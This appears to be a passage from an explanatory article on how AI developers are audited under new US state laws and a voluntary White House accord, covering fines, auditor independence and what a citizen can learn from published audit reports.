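Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer that has just crossed the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a citizen who spots a violation has to persuade that office to act.

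One new California law sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and another creates a registry of auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. According to CalMatters' summary of the registry bill, the state could investigate and remove auditors, and auditors could not retaliate against employees who blow the whistle. This would help a citizen judge the auditor, but not the safety of a particular model.

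Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to bring in outside evaluators, who could see far more than a reader of published reports. What the public learns will depend on the terms the evaluators work under, such as whether the developer can block some of their conclusions, as OpenAI could when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord in September. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports, but they did not promise to publish the reports. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord also doesn't set a common testing method. Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't define who may do the audits or what makes them independent, so an auditor could assess controls it had helped design. Her company sells such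 audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but anyone can check this omission by reading the accord.

A citizen who opens the first Illinois report in 2028 will be able to see who did the audit, what they examined and how much the developer blacked out. She should also read the developer's safety framework. The law requires each developer to write its own, and the audit tests whether the developer followed it. A clean report would mean that it did, but she could still decide that the framework was too weak.
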